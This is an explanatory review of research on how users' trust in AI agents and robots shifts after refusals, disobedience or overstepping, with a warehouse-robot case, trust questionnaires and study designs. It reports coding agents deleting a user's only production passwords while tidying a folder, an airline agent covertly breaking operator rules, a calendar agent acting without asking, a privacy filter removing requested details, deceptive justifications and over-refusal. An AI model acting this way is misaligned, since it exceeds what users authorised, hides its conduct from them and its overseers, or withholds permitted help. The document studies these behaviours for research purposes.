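# How users' trust in an AI agent changes after it refuses or disobeys instructions

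## What counts as refusal or disobedience, and why trust could rise or fall

An AI agent is a computer program or robot that carries out tasks for a person by taking its own actions, such as moving goods, editing files, booking flights or dealing with customers. People generally expect it to follow their instructions, but sometimes it declines one, does something else, or goes beyond the limits its user had in mind. The term "noncompliance" covers all of these cases. Researchers in robotics, psychology and software engineering study when agents should behave this way and how it affects users, especially their trust in the agent.

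*Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) describes a case in which a remote worker tests two warehouse robots. Both carry out the first order in the same way. The worker then tells each robot to put a pallet beside a certain stack, in a spot that happens to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot replies "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other replies "Sorry, I can't do that", cites the safety regulations, and does not place the pallet.

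### Kinds of noncompliance

The second robot's answer is a refusal, which means the agent declines an instruction and says so. The worker knows at once that the robot won't carry out the order and can repeat it, change it, or go and look at the exit.

Small changes to the story produce other kinds of noncompliance. If the robot announces that the pallet would block the exit and then sets it down by the far wall, this is open disobedience, because the robot acts against the instruction and the worker hears about it. If the robot says "Okay" and then uses the far wall anyway, the disobedience is covert. If it puts the pallet where the worker wanted it and then moves six others that nobody mentioned, because the aisle looked untidy, it is overstepping, which means taking actions its user did not authorise, usually while pursuing the assigned task. If the pallet is too heavy for the robot, it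 has failed through inability rather than defiance.

Ordinary speech blurs inability and refusal. A warehouse robot might say "I can't" when it means "I shouldn't." In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues separate the two with five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically capable of it, whether it is free to do it now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the action would violate a norm. Few people object when a robot says no on one of the first three grounds. Unease begins when the robot could do the task but declines because of its role or a norm.

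*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives ten examples that show how varied the reasons for non-compliance can be. A nurse robot puts off one patient's request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. An assistant refuses to send phishing emails. A household robot refuses to fetch a beer for an alcoholic, and a cleaning robot leaves a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor. A user would learn something quite different about the machine from each of these cases.

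Overstepping is harder to define because it depends on limits the user may never have stated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal test for agents that write and run software. An action counts as "overeager" if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes the computer's state or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. In the paper's leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk, some project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords along with the junk. The task was harmless and the agents completed it, but they wrongly inferred what they had permission to do. When the researchers removed a paragraph spelling out the scope of consent from otherwise identical prompts, the rate of overstepping by Claude Code,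 Anthropic's coding agent, rose from zero to 17.1 per cent. Milder overstepping also occurs in everyday assistance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes an agent that telephones an airport without being asked, and one that reads a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

An agent can likewise disobey covertly and still produce a good result. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines the log of an airline's customer-service agent that cancelled two duplicate bookings, as the customer wanted. The agent got full marks on a standard benchmark, but it had broken several of its operating rules, including one against replying to the customer and using a tool in the same message. As this case shows, an agent can disobey someone other than the user. The rules came from the agent's operator, so the customer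 had no reason to notice the violations and perhaps none to care.

Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing true disobedience, which requires some understanding of the instruction, with behaviour that merely fails to conform. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that a factory arm can look rebellious when it stops because of a faulty motor. A user's trust depends on what the user thinks happened, and the user may well mistake a fault for defiance or defiance for a fault.

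The refusal at the emergency exit is also an example of what Briggs and Wasylyshyn call constructive disobedience, in which an agent refuses or departs from an instruction to serve a higher rule or what the person really wants. Often the person and the agent want the same thing and differ only in what they know. On this reading, the worker would never have given the order if the exit had been in view. Mirsky's model for such behaviour is the guide dog, whose trainers teach it to stand still when its handler says "forward" and a car is coming.

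### What trust is, and what it is not

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a user's belief that the agent will help achieve the user's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is the most common definition in the field. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because someone who can check everything, or who has nothing to lose, hardly needs to trust. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of automation when the system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it fully.

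Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply that even if this is right, people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, and psychologists can study that.

Trust is easily confused with reliance, trustworthiness and satisfaction. Reliance is what the user does with the agent, such as delegating a task, accepting its output or skipping a check. Trustworthiness is whether the agent deserves trust, which people can misjudge. Satisfaction is how pleased the user is with a particular exchange. In the warehouse, the worker may be annoyed with the robot that refused, believe it will keep the building safe, and still send the other robot next time because the lorry is waiting. The refusal doesn't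 change how well the robot detects hazards. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people said they trusted a system but did not use it, and others in which people rated an AI's moral advice as untrustworthy but followed it. Questionnaire answers about trust are therefore weak evidence about use.

Trust also includes performance trust, the belief that an agent is reliable and competent, and moral trust, the belief that it is ethical, transparent and benevolent. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the sixteen-item version of a questionnaire in which people rate words such as "predictable", "consistent" and "skilled" for performance trust, and "sincere", "principled" and "has integrity" for moral trust. A calculator invites only performance trust, but an agent that declines to block a fire exit also invites moral judgement.

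### Why the direction is open

Refusing could raise trust because it shows that the robot is competent enough to detect the exit, which the worker had missed or ignored. It also shows that the robot gives weight to the safety of people in the building. Briggs and Wasylyshyn expected trust to rise for such reasons, and their participants rated the refusing robot higher overall.

They also gave reasons why it might not. People may expect more obedience from machines than from other people, and some may dislike any machine that refuses, whatever its reasons. An agent that sometimes declines is also harder to predict than one that always complies. Performance trust includes both predictability and skill, so a single refusal can raise it and lower it at the same time. A refusal also leaves the user without what they asked for. Mirsky allows that an override that contradicts a person's intuition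 may erode trust even when the outcome is good.

A refusal can also hurt the user's feelings. Linguists who study politeness use the word "face" for the public self-image that people try to protect. Positive face is the wish that others approve of oneself and of what one wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Face threat is the degree to which an utterance damages the listener's self-image or restricts the listener's freedom to act. Briggs and colleagues explain that a refusal on moral grounds does both, because it expresses disapproval of what the person wanted and stands in the way of getting it. They expect a robot that rebukes someone too harshly for a small wrong to lose esteem, as a rude colleague would. They also see a danger in being too mild, because a soft answer to a seriously wrong order can suggest that the robot partly approves. Pretending to accept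 the order and then quietly not carrying it out avoids the awkward moment but deceives the user, who may lose trust on finding out.

How a refusal affects trust depends largely on what the user wanted. Everett and colleagues review evidence that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, and that people are less likely to call an AI's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. If the same holds for refusals, an agent that protects strangers at its user's expense could lose the trust of that user, who decides whether to keep using it.

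The apparent benefit of explaining a refusal can also depend on when trust is measured. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust initially fell by about the same amount when a robot declined to help, whether or not it gave a reason. But trust later recovered better if the robot had explained its refusal.

The biggest uncertainty is probably how an agent's mistakes affect trust. Readers of the warehouse story learn that the exit is really there, but a remote worker who cannot see it has to rely on what the robot reports. Real agents will sometimes miss a hazard or refuse without good reason. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suggest that such mistakes could make people trust an agent less than one that always obeys, but their experiment tested only a robot whose refusal was correct.

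### Aha and Coman's framework

Much of this discussion goes back to *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017), which set out to replace the science-fiction picture of a robot uprising with a more ordinary one. Aha and Coman use "rebellion" broadly, to cover reluctance, protest, refusal and similar attitudes, and assume that the rebel normally shares at least some goals with the person it opposes.

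Aha and Coman classify rebellion in three ways. It is explicit when the agent openly objects and implicit when the agent only expresses a view that differs from everyone else's. It is inward-oriented when it concerns the agent's own behaviour and outward-oriented when the agent objects to what someone else is doing. It is reactive when it answers a request and proactive when the agent raises the matter itself. The robot at the emergency exit is an explicit, inward-oriented, reactive rebel. A robot that saw a worker blocking the exit and spoke up would be outward-oriented and proactive. Aha and Coman reserve "non-compliance" for inward-oriented, reactive rebellion, which is narrower than the umbrella sense.

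The framework also divides an episode into four stages:

- **Pre-rebellion:** the agent observes changes that bear on its motives, and may already consider how to phrase a "no" so as not to spoil a long collaboration.
- **Rebellion deliberation:** it weighs the factors that drive it to object, such as a safety rule, together with others that affect whether objecting is worthwhile, such as the chance of success. This can happen within the stages before and after it.
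- **Rebellion execution:** it expresses the objection, in words or in behaviour. One handheld tool that they cite can physically resist a wrong movement.
- **Post-rebellion:** it responds to people's reactions, by insisting or giving way, and tries to manage the relationship.

Trust becomes relevant in the last stage. Aha and Coman write that rebellion strains trust and can raise or lower it, depending on what caused the rebellion and how the parties behaved afterwards. In their example, an engineer named Cara refuses to go on with a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a flaw that could kill people, and her standing as an expert may well grow as a result.

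The story is plausible, but Cara is imaginary and is most naturally read as a human. The paper is a conceptual proposal with no data. It also assumes that explanation and negotiation accompany the protest wherever possible. This leaves out covert disobedience, where the aftermath it describes cannot begin until somebody finds out. The framework also fits overstepping badly, since an agent that deletes a password file while tidying isn't objecting to anything. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018), which presents a later version of the framework, adds that an agent might justify its rebellion with a sincere or deceptive story. If so, trust could recover for bad reasons as well as good ones after a rebellion.

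### Social costs

The social costs of noncompliance are lost trust, frustration, extra checking by wary users, abandonment of the agent, and harm to other people. Lee and See describe part of this, using "disuse" for rejecting what an automated system can do and "misuse" for relying on a system inappropriately.

Losing trust in an agent is not always harmful. Everett and colleagues argue that the aim should be calibrated trust, which matches what the system deserves, and that more trust is not always better. A developer is right to become suspicious of an agent that has destroyed the only copy of some passwords. The harm in that case is the lost passwords and the hours of checking that follow.

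The harms of noncompliance have to be weighed against the harms of obeying. The obedient warehouse robot annoys nobody but blocks a fire exit. An assistant that sends phishing emails on request satisfies its user but harms everyone who falls for them. The people harmed in such cases have usually had no say. For this reason, Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects bystanders, who cannot consent to the risk. This distinction is hard to apply because they would also let a user override a refusal based on law, provided the user accepts liability. The robot at the exit has both grounds for refusing, since a regulation forbids blocking the exit and doing so endangers other workers.

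The two sets of drawbacks also differ in how visible they are. The worker notices a refusal immediately because the job is left undone, whereas a blocked exit does harm only if there is a fire. Over-refusal, in which an agent turns down a request that was harmless or that it could have answered, is simpler, because the user is inconvenienced and nobody is any safer.

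## How a change in trust is measured

Nobody can observe trust directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat it as something researchers must infer from what people say and do. They separate people's perception of an agent's qualities, their attitude of trust towards it, and the risks they take with it. Questionnaires measure the perceptions and the attitude, while behaviour shows the risk-taking. They also complain that researchers often write their own questions without testing them, or report a result about "trust" when they have measured only one part of it. These practices are a particular problem for studies of noncompliance, because some trust questionnaires count an agent's obedience as part of trust.

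### Questionnaires

Briggs and Wasylyshyn had the same people rate the two warehouse robots on three established questionnaires and a single question, so their study is useful for comparing the methods.

| Questionnaire | Items | Answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction (TPS-HRI) | 40, or 14 in the short form | 0 to 100 per cent of the time | "Follow directions" |
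| Reliance Intention Scale (RIS) | 10 | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | "When the task is hard, I feel like I could depend on the system" |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 20 | 0 (not at all) to 5 (very) | "Principled" |
| Single item | 1 | 0 (not at all) to 5 (very) | "Trustworthy" |

In the TPS-HRI, which Schaefer published in 2016, respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will behave in a certain way or have a certain quality. Researchers reverse the scores for negative items, such as "malfunction", and average the answers into a score between 0 and 100. The full list, reproduced in HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), includes "reliable", "tell the truth" and "know the difference between friend and foe". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) objects that many of these items treat the machine as if it were human. In the fourteen-item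 short form, however, eleven items concern performance and three concern communication, according to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and an assistive robot.

Two of the eleven are "follow directions" and "perform exactly as instructed". A robot that refuses an order scores lower on both, however good its reason. Suppose it carries out nine orders and rightly refuses the tenth. An accurate respondent would give it 90 per cent on each item, compared with 100 per cent for a robot that always obeys. This lowers the fourteen-item average by 1.4 points. A respondent who thinks only of the refused order would answer 0 per cent to both, lowering the average by 14 points. Either drop can occur without the respondent losing any confidence in the robot. In the warehouse study, the robot that refused scored higher overall but about two steps lower on these items, on an eleven-step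 scale. Leaving them out would raise its overall lead from 1.0 to roughly 1.5 steps.

Small changes to the scale can make the problem better or worse. On the original scale, people predict what the robot will do. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) put the items into the past tense, so people rated how often the robot "did" follow directions. After a refusal, answering that item is close to simply recalling whether the robot obeyed. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a different set of fourteen items, which left out both obedience items and included "makes adequate decisions on its own". A correct refusal could lower a robot's score on a list with the obedience items but raise it on this one. Researchers can address this by publishing results for each item, as Briggs and Wasylyshyn did for the most informative ones, or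 by reporting the total with and without the obedience items.

The RIS measures what users would be willing to do. Lyons and Guznov built it from four statements that earlier researchers had written about employees' trust in top management, and added six more. Briggs and Wasylyshyn report one item about wanting to have the system on a very hard task, and another about wishing for a good way to monitor its decisions. Neither describes obedience, so a refusal doesn't automatically lower the score. But users are only predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions may be wrong.

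The MDMT is the questionnaire best suited to separating performance trust from moral trust. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how 92 people sorted 41 words and phrases about trust into two to six groups of their choosing. The groupings fitted five dimensions, two for performance trust and three for moral trust, and each dimension became a subscale of four items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all the items, including "meticulous" under competent, "candid" under transparent and "has goodwill" under benevolent. Researchers average the four answers for each subscale separately, so a refusal can lower a robot's rating on "predictable" and raise it on "principled" without the two effects cancelling out.

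The subscales may not be fully separate, however. Malle and Ullman report that they often correlate above 0.5, possibly because people form one general impression of a robot that influences every answer. But they also cite an experiment by Ullman in which information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than any others. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) questions how much such tests prove, because participants were judging a sentence about a robot rather than interacting with one.

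A single question is quick, and Malle and Ullman accept that it may be enough if it specifies what the user is trusting the agent to do. Otherwise, each person has to decide what kind of trust it means. After the refusal at the emergency exit, a worker might trust the robot to keep the building safe but not to load a lorry by six o'clock, and one rating of "trustworthy" doesn't show which of these the worker had in mind.

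### The "does not fit" option

Some people think it makes no sense to call a robot sincere, so the MDMT lets them answer "does not fit". Briggs and Wasylyshyn added the same option to the other two questionnaires and left these answers out of the averages.

Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, tested what happens when people can mark questionnaire items as inapplicable to robots. In their first experiment, people read about a robot that guides them through a burning building. They marked 34 per cent of the items about sincerity and ethics as inapplicable to robots in general, compared with 7 per cent of the items about capability and reliability. In a second experiment, some participants read the fire story and others read about a humanoid robot that promises not to freeze their spaceship in a computer game, freezes it, and apologises. Those who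 read the fire story marked 19 per cent of the sincerity and ethics items as inapplicable to any robot, compared with 4 per cent for those who read about the game. The robots also looked different, so the broken promise may not be the whole cause, but people's views about whether moral words apply to robots clearly depend on which robot they are judging.

A robot that refuses an order by citing a safety rule may lead people to judge it morally for the first time, which can lower its average trust score. In an invented example, a user rates all eight performance items at 4 and marks all twelve moral items "does not fit", for an average of 4.0. After the robot refuses an order, the user keeps every performance rating at 4 but now rates each moral item at 3. The average over all twenty items drops to 3.4, although the user has not lowered any rating. Reporting performance trust and moral trust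 separately, as Briggs and Wasylyshyn did, largely avoids this problem.

Forcing everyone to answer can make scores harder to interpret. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that average scores barely differed with or without an option to mark items as inapplicable, but the items that many people considered inapplicable drew more answers at the midpoint, or at 0 per cent on the TPS-HRI. A midpoint answer can therefore mean "I can't say" as well as moderate trust. Participants with similar beliefs also gave opposite ratings. Some rated a robot high on honesty because it cannot lie, while others rated it low because it has no feelings.

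### What users do with the agent

Researchers can also watch what users do. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* lists measures such as whether people choose to do a task by hand, what level of automation they select and whether they accept advice. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), players of a map game received a recommended square, and the researchers treated a choice close to that square as a sign of reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examined actions such as copying and pasting a chatbot's text, and added a trust questionnaire after each task.

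A refusal produces no output to accept, so researchers have to look at what the user does next. In the warehouse, they could give the worker ten more pallets to move, a choice between the two robots and a hand trolley, and a camera that takes twenty seconds to load. They could then count:

- **Delegating again:** how many of the ten jobs the worker gives to the robot that refused.
- **Accepting output:** how often the worker signs off a job on the robot's word.
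- **Overriding:** how often the worker cancels the robot's action or does the job again.
- **Paying to check:** how often the worker spends twenty seconds on the camera.

None of these behavioural measures captures trust alone. A worker who overrides the refusal at the exit may doubt the robot's judgement, or may accept it and not care about the regulation. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them considers it trustworthy. Behaviour also doesn't always match questionnaire answers. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between stated trust and behaviour, and others that found large gaps, which one group of researchers named the "trust reliance paradox". *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* therefore recommends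 combining the two kinds of measure.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Of the four behaviours, paying to check has the strongest theoretical case as a measure of trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers who use economic games usually count cooperation as trust, although trust is only one of the reasons people cooperate. Defining trust as a state of mind avoids this problem but leaves researchers nothing to observe. The paper builds on an older idea, that trusting someone means no longer checking what they do, which is useful because checking takes time and effort.

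In the mathematical model, two players meet repeatedly and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Checking what the other did reduces a player's payoff by ε. The strategy "tit for tat" copies the partner's last move, so it loses ε every round. A trusting player starts the same way but keeps a count of the partner's cooperative moves minus the defections. Once the count passes a threshold, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks with probability p, which lowers the average loss to pε per round. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round.

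Checking less often leaves the trusting player open to exploitation, because a partner could behave well until the threshold and then defect every time. If n rounds remain and the player checks each with probability p, the player can expect to lose out in (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p of them before a check exposes the partner. With a 10 per cent chance of checking and twenty rounds left, the player would lose out in almost nine. Even so, Perret and colleagues found that trusting strategies spread through their model populations, and that they helped cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong and monitoring substantially reduced a player's payoff. They also helped when players sometimes defected by accident, because a slip that nobody sees doesn't start a cycle of retaliation.

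This definition distinguishes a worker who trusts the robot from one who delegates to it only because there is no other robot to use, since only the second keeps checking on it through the camera. In the warehouse study, participants much preferred the robot that had refused as a companion for hard tasks, but their wish for a way to monitor the robots was almost equally strong for both. By the monitoring definition, the refusal may have led participants to admire the robot more without trusting it more. The evidence is weak because it comes from one questionnaire item about a wish, but an experiment in which participants must give up something real to check on the robot could settle the matter.

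What a worker checks also matters. After a refusal, a worker may use the camera to test the robot's reason by seeing whether the pallet would have blocked the exit. If the reason was true, the worker may check less afterwards. Researchers who counted checks only in the first few minutes would record a loss of trust, while a longer study might find a gain.

People also stop monitoring for reasons other than trust. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests, and it suspects that reviewing them becomes a habit. An earlier Anthropic analysis, described in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic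 called this an accumulation of trust, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble. Users who lost faith in the agent early on may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining ones look more trusting. To use monitoring as a measure of trust, researchers need to keep the effort it takes constant, count every form of it and keep track of people who leave.

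### Side-by-side and before-and-after designs

Researchers also need something to compare their measure of trust with. Briggs and Wasylyshyn used a side-by-side design, in which everyone read about both robots and then rated each one. Individual differences matter less in this design, because a generous rater is generous to both robots. But a real user rarely sees what an obedient robot would have done in the same situation, and seeing the blocked exit next to the refusal makes the refusal look wise. Briggs and Wasylyshyn also point out that the design measures a difference between two agents, not a change in anyone's trust.

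A before-and-after design measures a change in trust if both ratings concern the same thing. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), participants first rated a robot from a still picture and later from a video of it in action, so part of any change must come from simply seeing the robot move and speak. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 30 students played Pac-Man, first alone and then with an AI agent that sometimes asked for advice. The share who agreed that they trusted AI rose from 20 to 70 per cent, but the first statement was about AI agents in general and the second was about "this particular AI agent". Someone who distrusts AI agents in general but trusts this one could give both answers without changing their mind. Every participant also played with the agent, so there was no comparison group to show how the answers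 would have changed without it.

In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly divide users into two groups. Everyone works with the agent for a while and rates their trust in it from 1 to 7. The agent then refuses an instruction from each user in one group and, for comparison, carries out the same instruction for the other group. Everyone then rates their trust again.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
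|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refuses | 5.2 | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent complies | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| Estimated effect of refusing | | | −1.1 |

The effect is −0.8 minus 0.3, or −1.1. Researchers who had studied only the first group would have reported a loss of 0.8 and missed the 0.3 points that users would probably have gained from a little more experience if the agent had complied. Studying only the first group can also overstate the loss. If trust in the second group had fallen to 4.8, perhaps because the session was long and dull, the same drop of 0.8 would imply an effect of only −0.4. The calculation assumes that, without the refusal, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable, but it would be a poor one if the refused users were those who had asked for something dangerous.

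The first rating is useful even when participants are assigned to groups at random. In a small study, one group may happen to start half a point higher, and comparing only the final ratings would then count that difference as part of the effect. In the example, both groups start at 5.2, so comparing only the final ratings also gives −1.1.

Researchers must also decide what the comparison agent does. If it obeys an order to block an exit, the study compares refusing with causing a hazard. If it obeys a harmless order, the two groups differ in what they asked for as well as in the response they got. In both cases, only the comparison group gets its pallet moved. A third group, whose robot breaks down and leaves the job undone, would help to show how much of the −1.1 comes from the refusal and how much from the missing result. The average also doesn't show how much users differ, since it would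 be −1.1 whether everyone lost about 1.1 points or half the users lost 2.2 points and the other half lost none.

### Repeated ratings over a session

Two ratings cannot show whether trust recovers, so some researchers collect more. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes an experiment in which people completed the MDMT after each of five parts of a session with a small humanoid robot. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly but the change in performance trust was not statistically significant, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Overall trust rose again after an attempt to repair it. But technical faults left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis, and the change in performance trust was close to significant (p = 0.07), so a larger study might well have found a significant change.

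*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) used repeated ratings to study agents that take the initiative. Thirty participants read logs of an imaginary week and rated their trust at Days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, a language student tells a calendar agent always to ask before adding a review session. It asks on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards. The slot is free and the entry is correct, so the agent's only fault is acting without permission. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 when one that had ignored them began to respect them. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated its last action as highly appropriate. Stopping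 after the second rating would have missed the partial recovery, and asking only about the last action would not have shown that trust was still below its starting level.

People who are asked the same questions repeatedly get bored and start to answer without thinking. For repeated measurement, Malle and Ullman recommend a ten-item version of the MDMT, with two items from each subscale.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

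Because recruiting people is slow and developers want to test thousands of runs, Oh and colleagues also used LLM judges, which are language models that score text against written criteria. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, places agents in simulated projects that last seven to ten days. Two judge models read what the user would have seen and rate five aspects of trust from 1 to 5: understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith. The researchers separately record how often the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something, suggesting it or carrying it out.

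The LLM judges' trust scores correlated far more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with respect for the user's limits (0.23). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the right degree of initiative in only 52 per cent of tasks, but the judges gave it 4.72 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence. Human readers reacted sharply to a single misstep, even when the work was correct. This suggests that an LLM judge would miss much of the trust that an agent loses by overstepping.

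The comparison isn't exact because the people and the judges rated different sets of logs. Also, many of the agents' errors were failures to act when the user had told them to go ahead, which people may forgive more easily. The two judges agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.89), but they could both be wrong about people in the same way. Oh and colleagues state that the scores are not direct measurements of human trust. Before relying on such a judge, researchers would need to show that it predicts how real users rate the same logs, including those where the agent does good work that nobody authorised.

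### Benchmarks that call good conduct "trust"

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "trust" in another sense. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, and they tested Fo and its rivals on simulated errands. Some errands contain a trap. For example, a user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft email that the user hasn't approved, and the agent ought to ask before sending it. The "trust rate" is the share of trap runs without a violation. Fo had 10 violations in 172 runs, a trust rate of 94 per cent, while three general-purpose models with basic instructions scored between 59 and 75 per cent.

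The test sensibly includes a check for agents that refuse everything. Each trap is paired with a version in which one detail is different and the agent should act. Fo passed 91 per cent of these versions, slightly fewer than the other models. However, a program played the user, and no person rated anything. The program could not become suspicious or decide to switch to another assistant. The trust rate measures how the agent behaves, which partly determines whether it deserves trust, but a user's actual trust could be much higher or lower.

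Fo has a privacy filter that removes personal details from outgoing messages. In most of the messages it changed, the filter removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. This small act of disobedience did not change any graded outcome, but a user who found out might well be annoyed. Fo also asked its simulated user more questions than the other models did, which a real user might find either reassuring or tiresome.

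### Unnoticed disobedience

A trust rating reflects what the user believes the agent did. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, had 15 people set up the security of a work computer with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks and then, without warning, bad advice for two, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, according to records of their actions. If an agent misbehaves and nobody notices, trust scores will not fall, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that disobedience is harmless. A further complication, suggested by the paper's title, is that people may follow advice they already doubt.

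Oh and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had asked first or acted first. Researchers can use such a question to separate people who noticed the overstepping and accepted it from people who missed it. To study covert disobedience, they also need to measure trust both while the disobedience is hidden and after the user has learned of it.

### Demand effects

Participants sometimes guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Guessing is easy when participants compare two robots that differ in a single reply, or when they rate trust repeatedly. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the sample page for Day 4 repeats the user's demand for confirmation, describes how the agent ignored it, and reminds participants of the trust rating they gave on Day 2. A conscientious participant would almost certainly infer that a lower rating was expected. Trust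 may really have dropped, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Lit and colleagues kept participants from guessing the study's purpose by telling them that they were testing how useful the chatbot was, and revealed the real purpose only at the end. Shajari and colleagues made their questionnaires anonymous because people like to appear in a good light, and mixed positive statements with negative ones because people tend to agree with whatever they read. Participants can still guess the purpose of an anonymous questionnaire. Behavioural measures are less vulnerable to this, especially when participants must give up time or money to check the agent.

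### Satisfaction in place of trust

Researchers may mistake a refused user's annoyance for distrust. The risk is greatest when they have only satisfaction ratings, as in many studies of chatbots, but it also exists with trust questionnaires. One item in the short TPS-HRI is about how often the robot will "meet the needs of the mission/task", and a worker may give a low answer out of irritation that the robot refused to move a pallet out of the aisle.

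Researchers can reduce the confusion by also asking whether the worker would let the robot do a different task, such as carrying glass past a crowd.

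## Studies in which people judge a disobedient agent from a written scenario

Researchers can't reasonably have a robot block a real fire exit to study how people react, so much of the evidence on disobedience and trust comes from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read and then rate. The warehouse story is one of these, and its results show that a single refusal can affect different parts of trust in different ways.

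### The warehouse study

Briggs and Wasylyshyn recruited 60 volunteers by email at two US Navy research centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. The volunteers were unpaid and mostly men, and their average age was 42. After reading about the two robots, half rated the obedient one first and half rated the one that refused first. Everyone could reread the transcripts at any time.

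| Measure | Range | Robot that refused | Robot that obeyed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust (MDMT) | 0 to 5 | 4.27 | 3.62 | 0.65 |
| Moral trust (MDMT) | 0 to 5 | 4.26 | 3.46 | 0.80 |
| Reliance intention (RIS) | 1 to 7 | 4.38 | 2.86 | 1.52 |
| Short TPS-HRI | 11 steps | 9.63 | 8.63 | 1.00 |
| "Trustworthy" | 0 to 5 | 3.75 | 2.84 | 0.91 |

All five differences are statistically significant, and the largest, relative to the length of the scale, is in reliance intention. If individual differences on that scale follow a bell curve, as they appear to, about five in six participants were more willing to rely on the robot that refused than on the one that blocked the exit, and about one in six were less willing. The refusing robot's score of 4.38 is only slightly above the midpoint of 4, so the gap could come as much from blocking the exit lowering people's willingness to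 rely on a robot as from refusing raising it.

The refusal mainly made the robot look more skilled. The refusing robot scored 1.10 points higher on the MDMT's competence items and 0.99 higher on the ethical items, but only 0.15 higher on the reliability items, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with 55 people. On the reliance questionnaire, it had its biggest leads on the items about wanting the robot on a very hard task (2.15 points) and being able to depend on it when a task is hard (2.05).

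Participants rated the refusing robot 0.76 steps lower on the eleven-step scale for "predictable", which Briggs and Wasylyshyn call a predictability penalty. On its own the result is weak, because a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from about 1.8 steps lower to 0.3 steps higher. Answers also varied more on this item than on any other they report. People may have interpreted it differently, since a robot can be predictable because it always obeys orders or because it always follows safety regulations, depending on which of these the observer knows. But they found a similar penalty in their earlier study, so the effect is probably real, if small.

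Participants' wish to monitor the two robots differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error is about half a point, so a large difference is unlikely.

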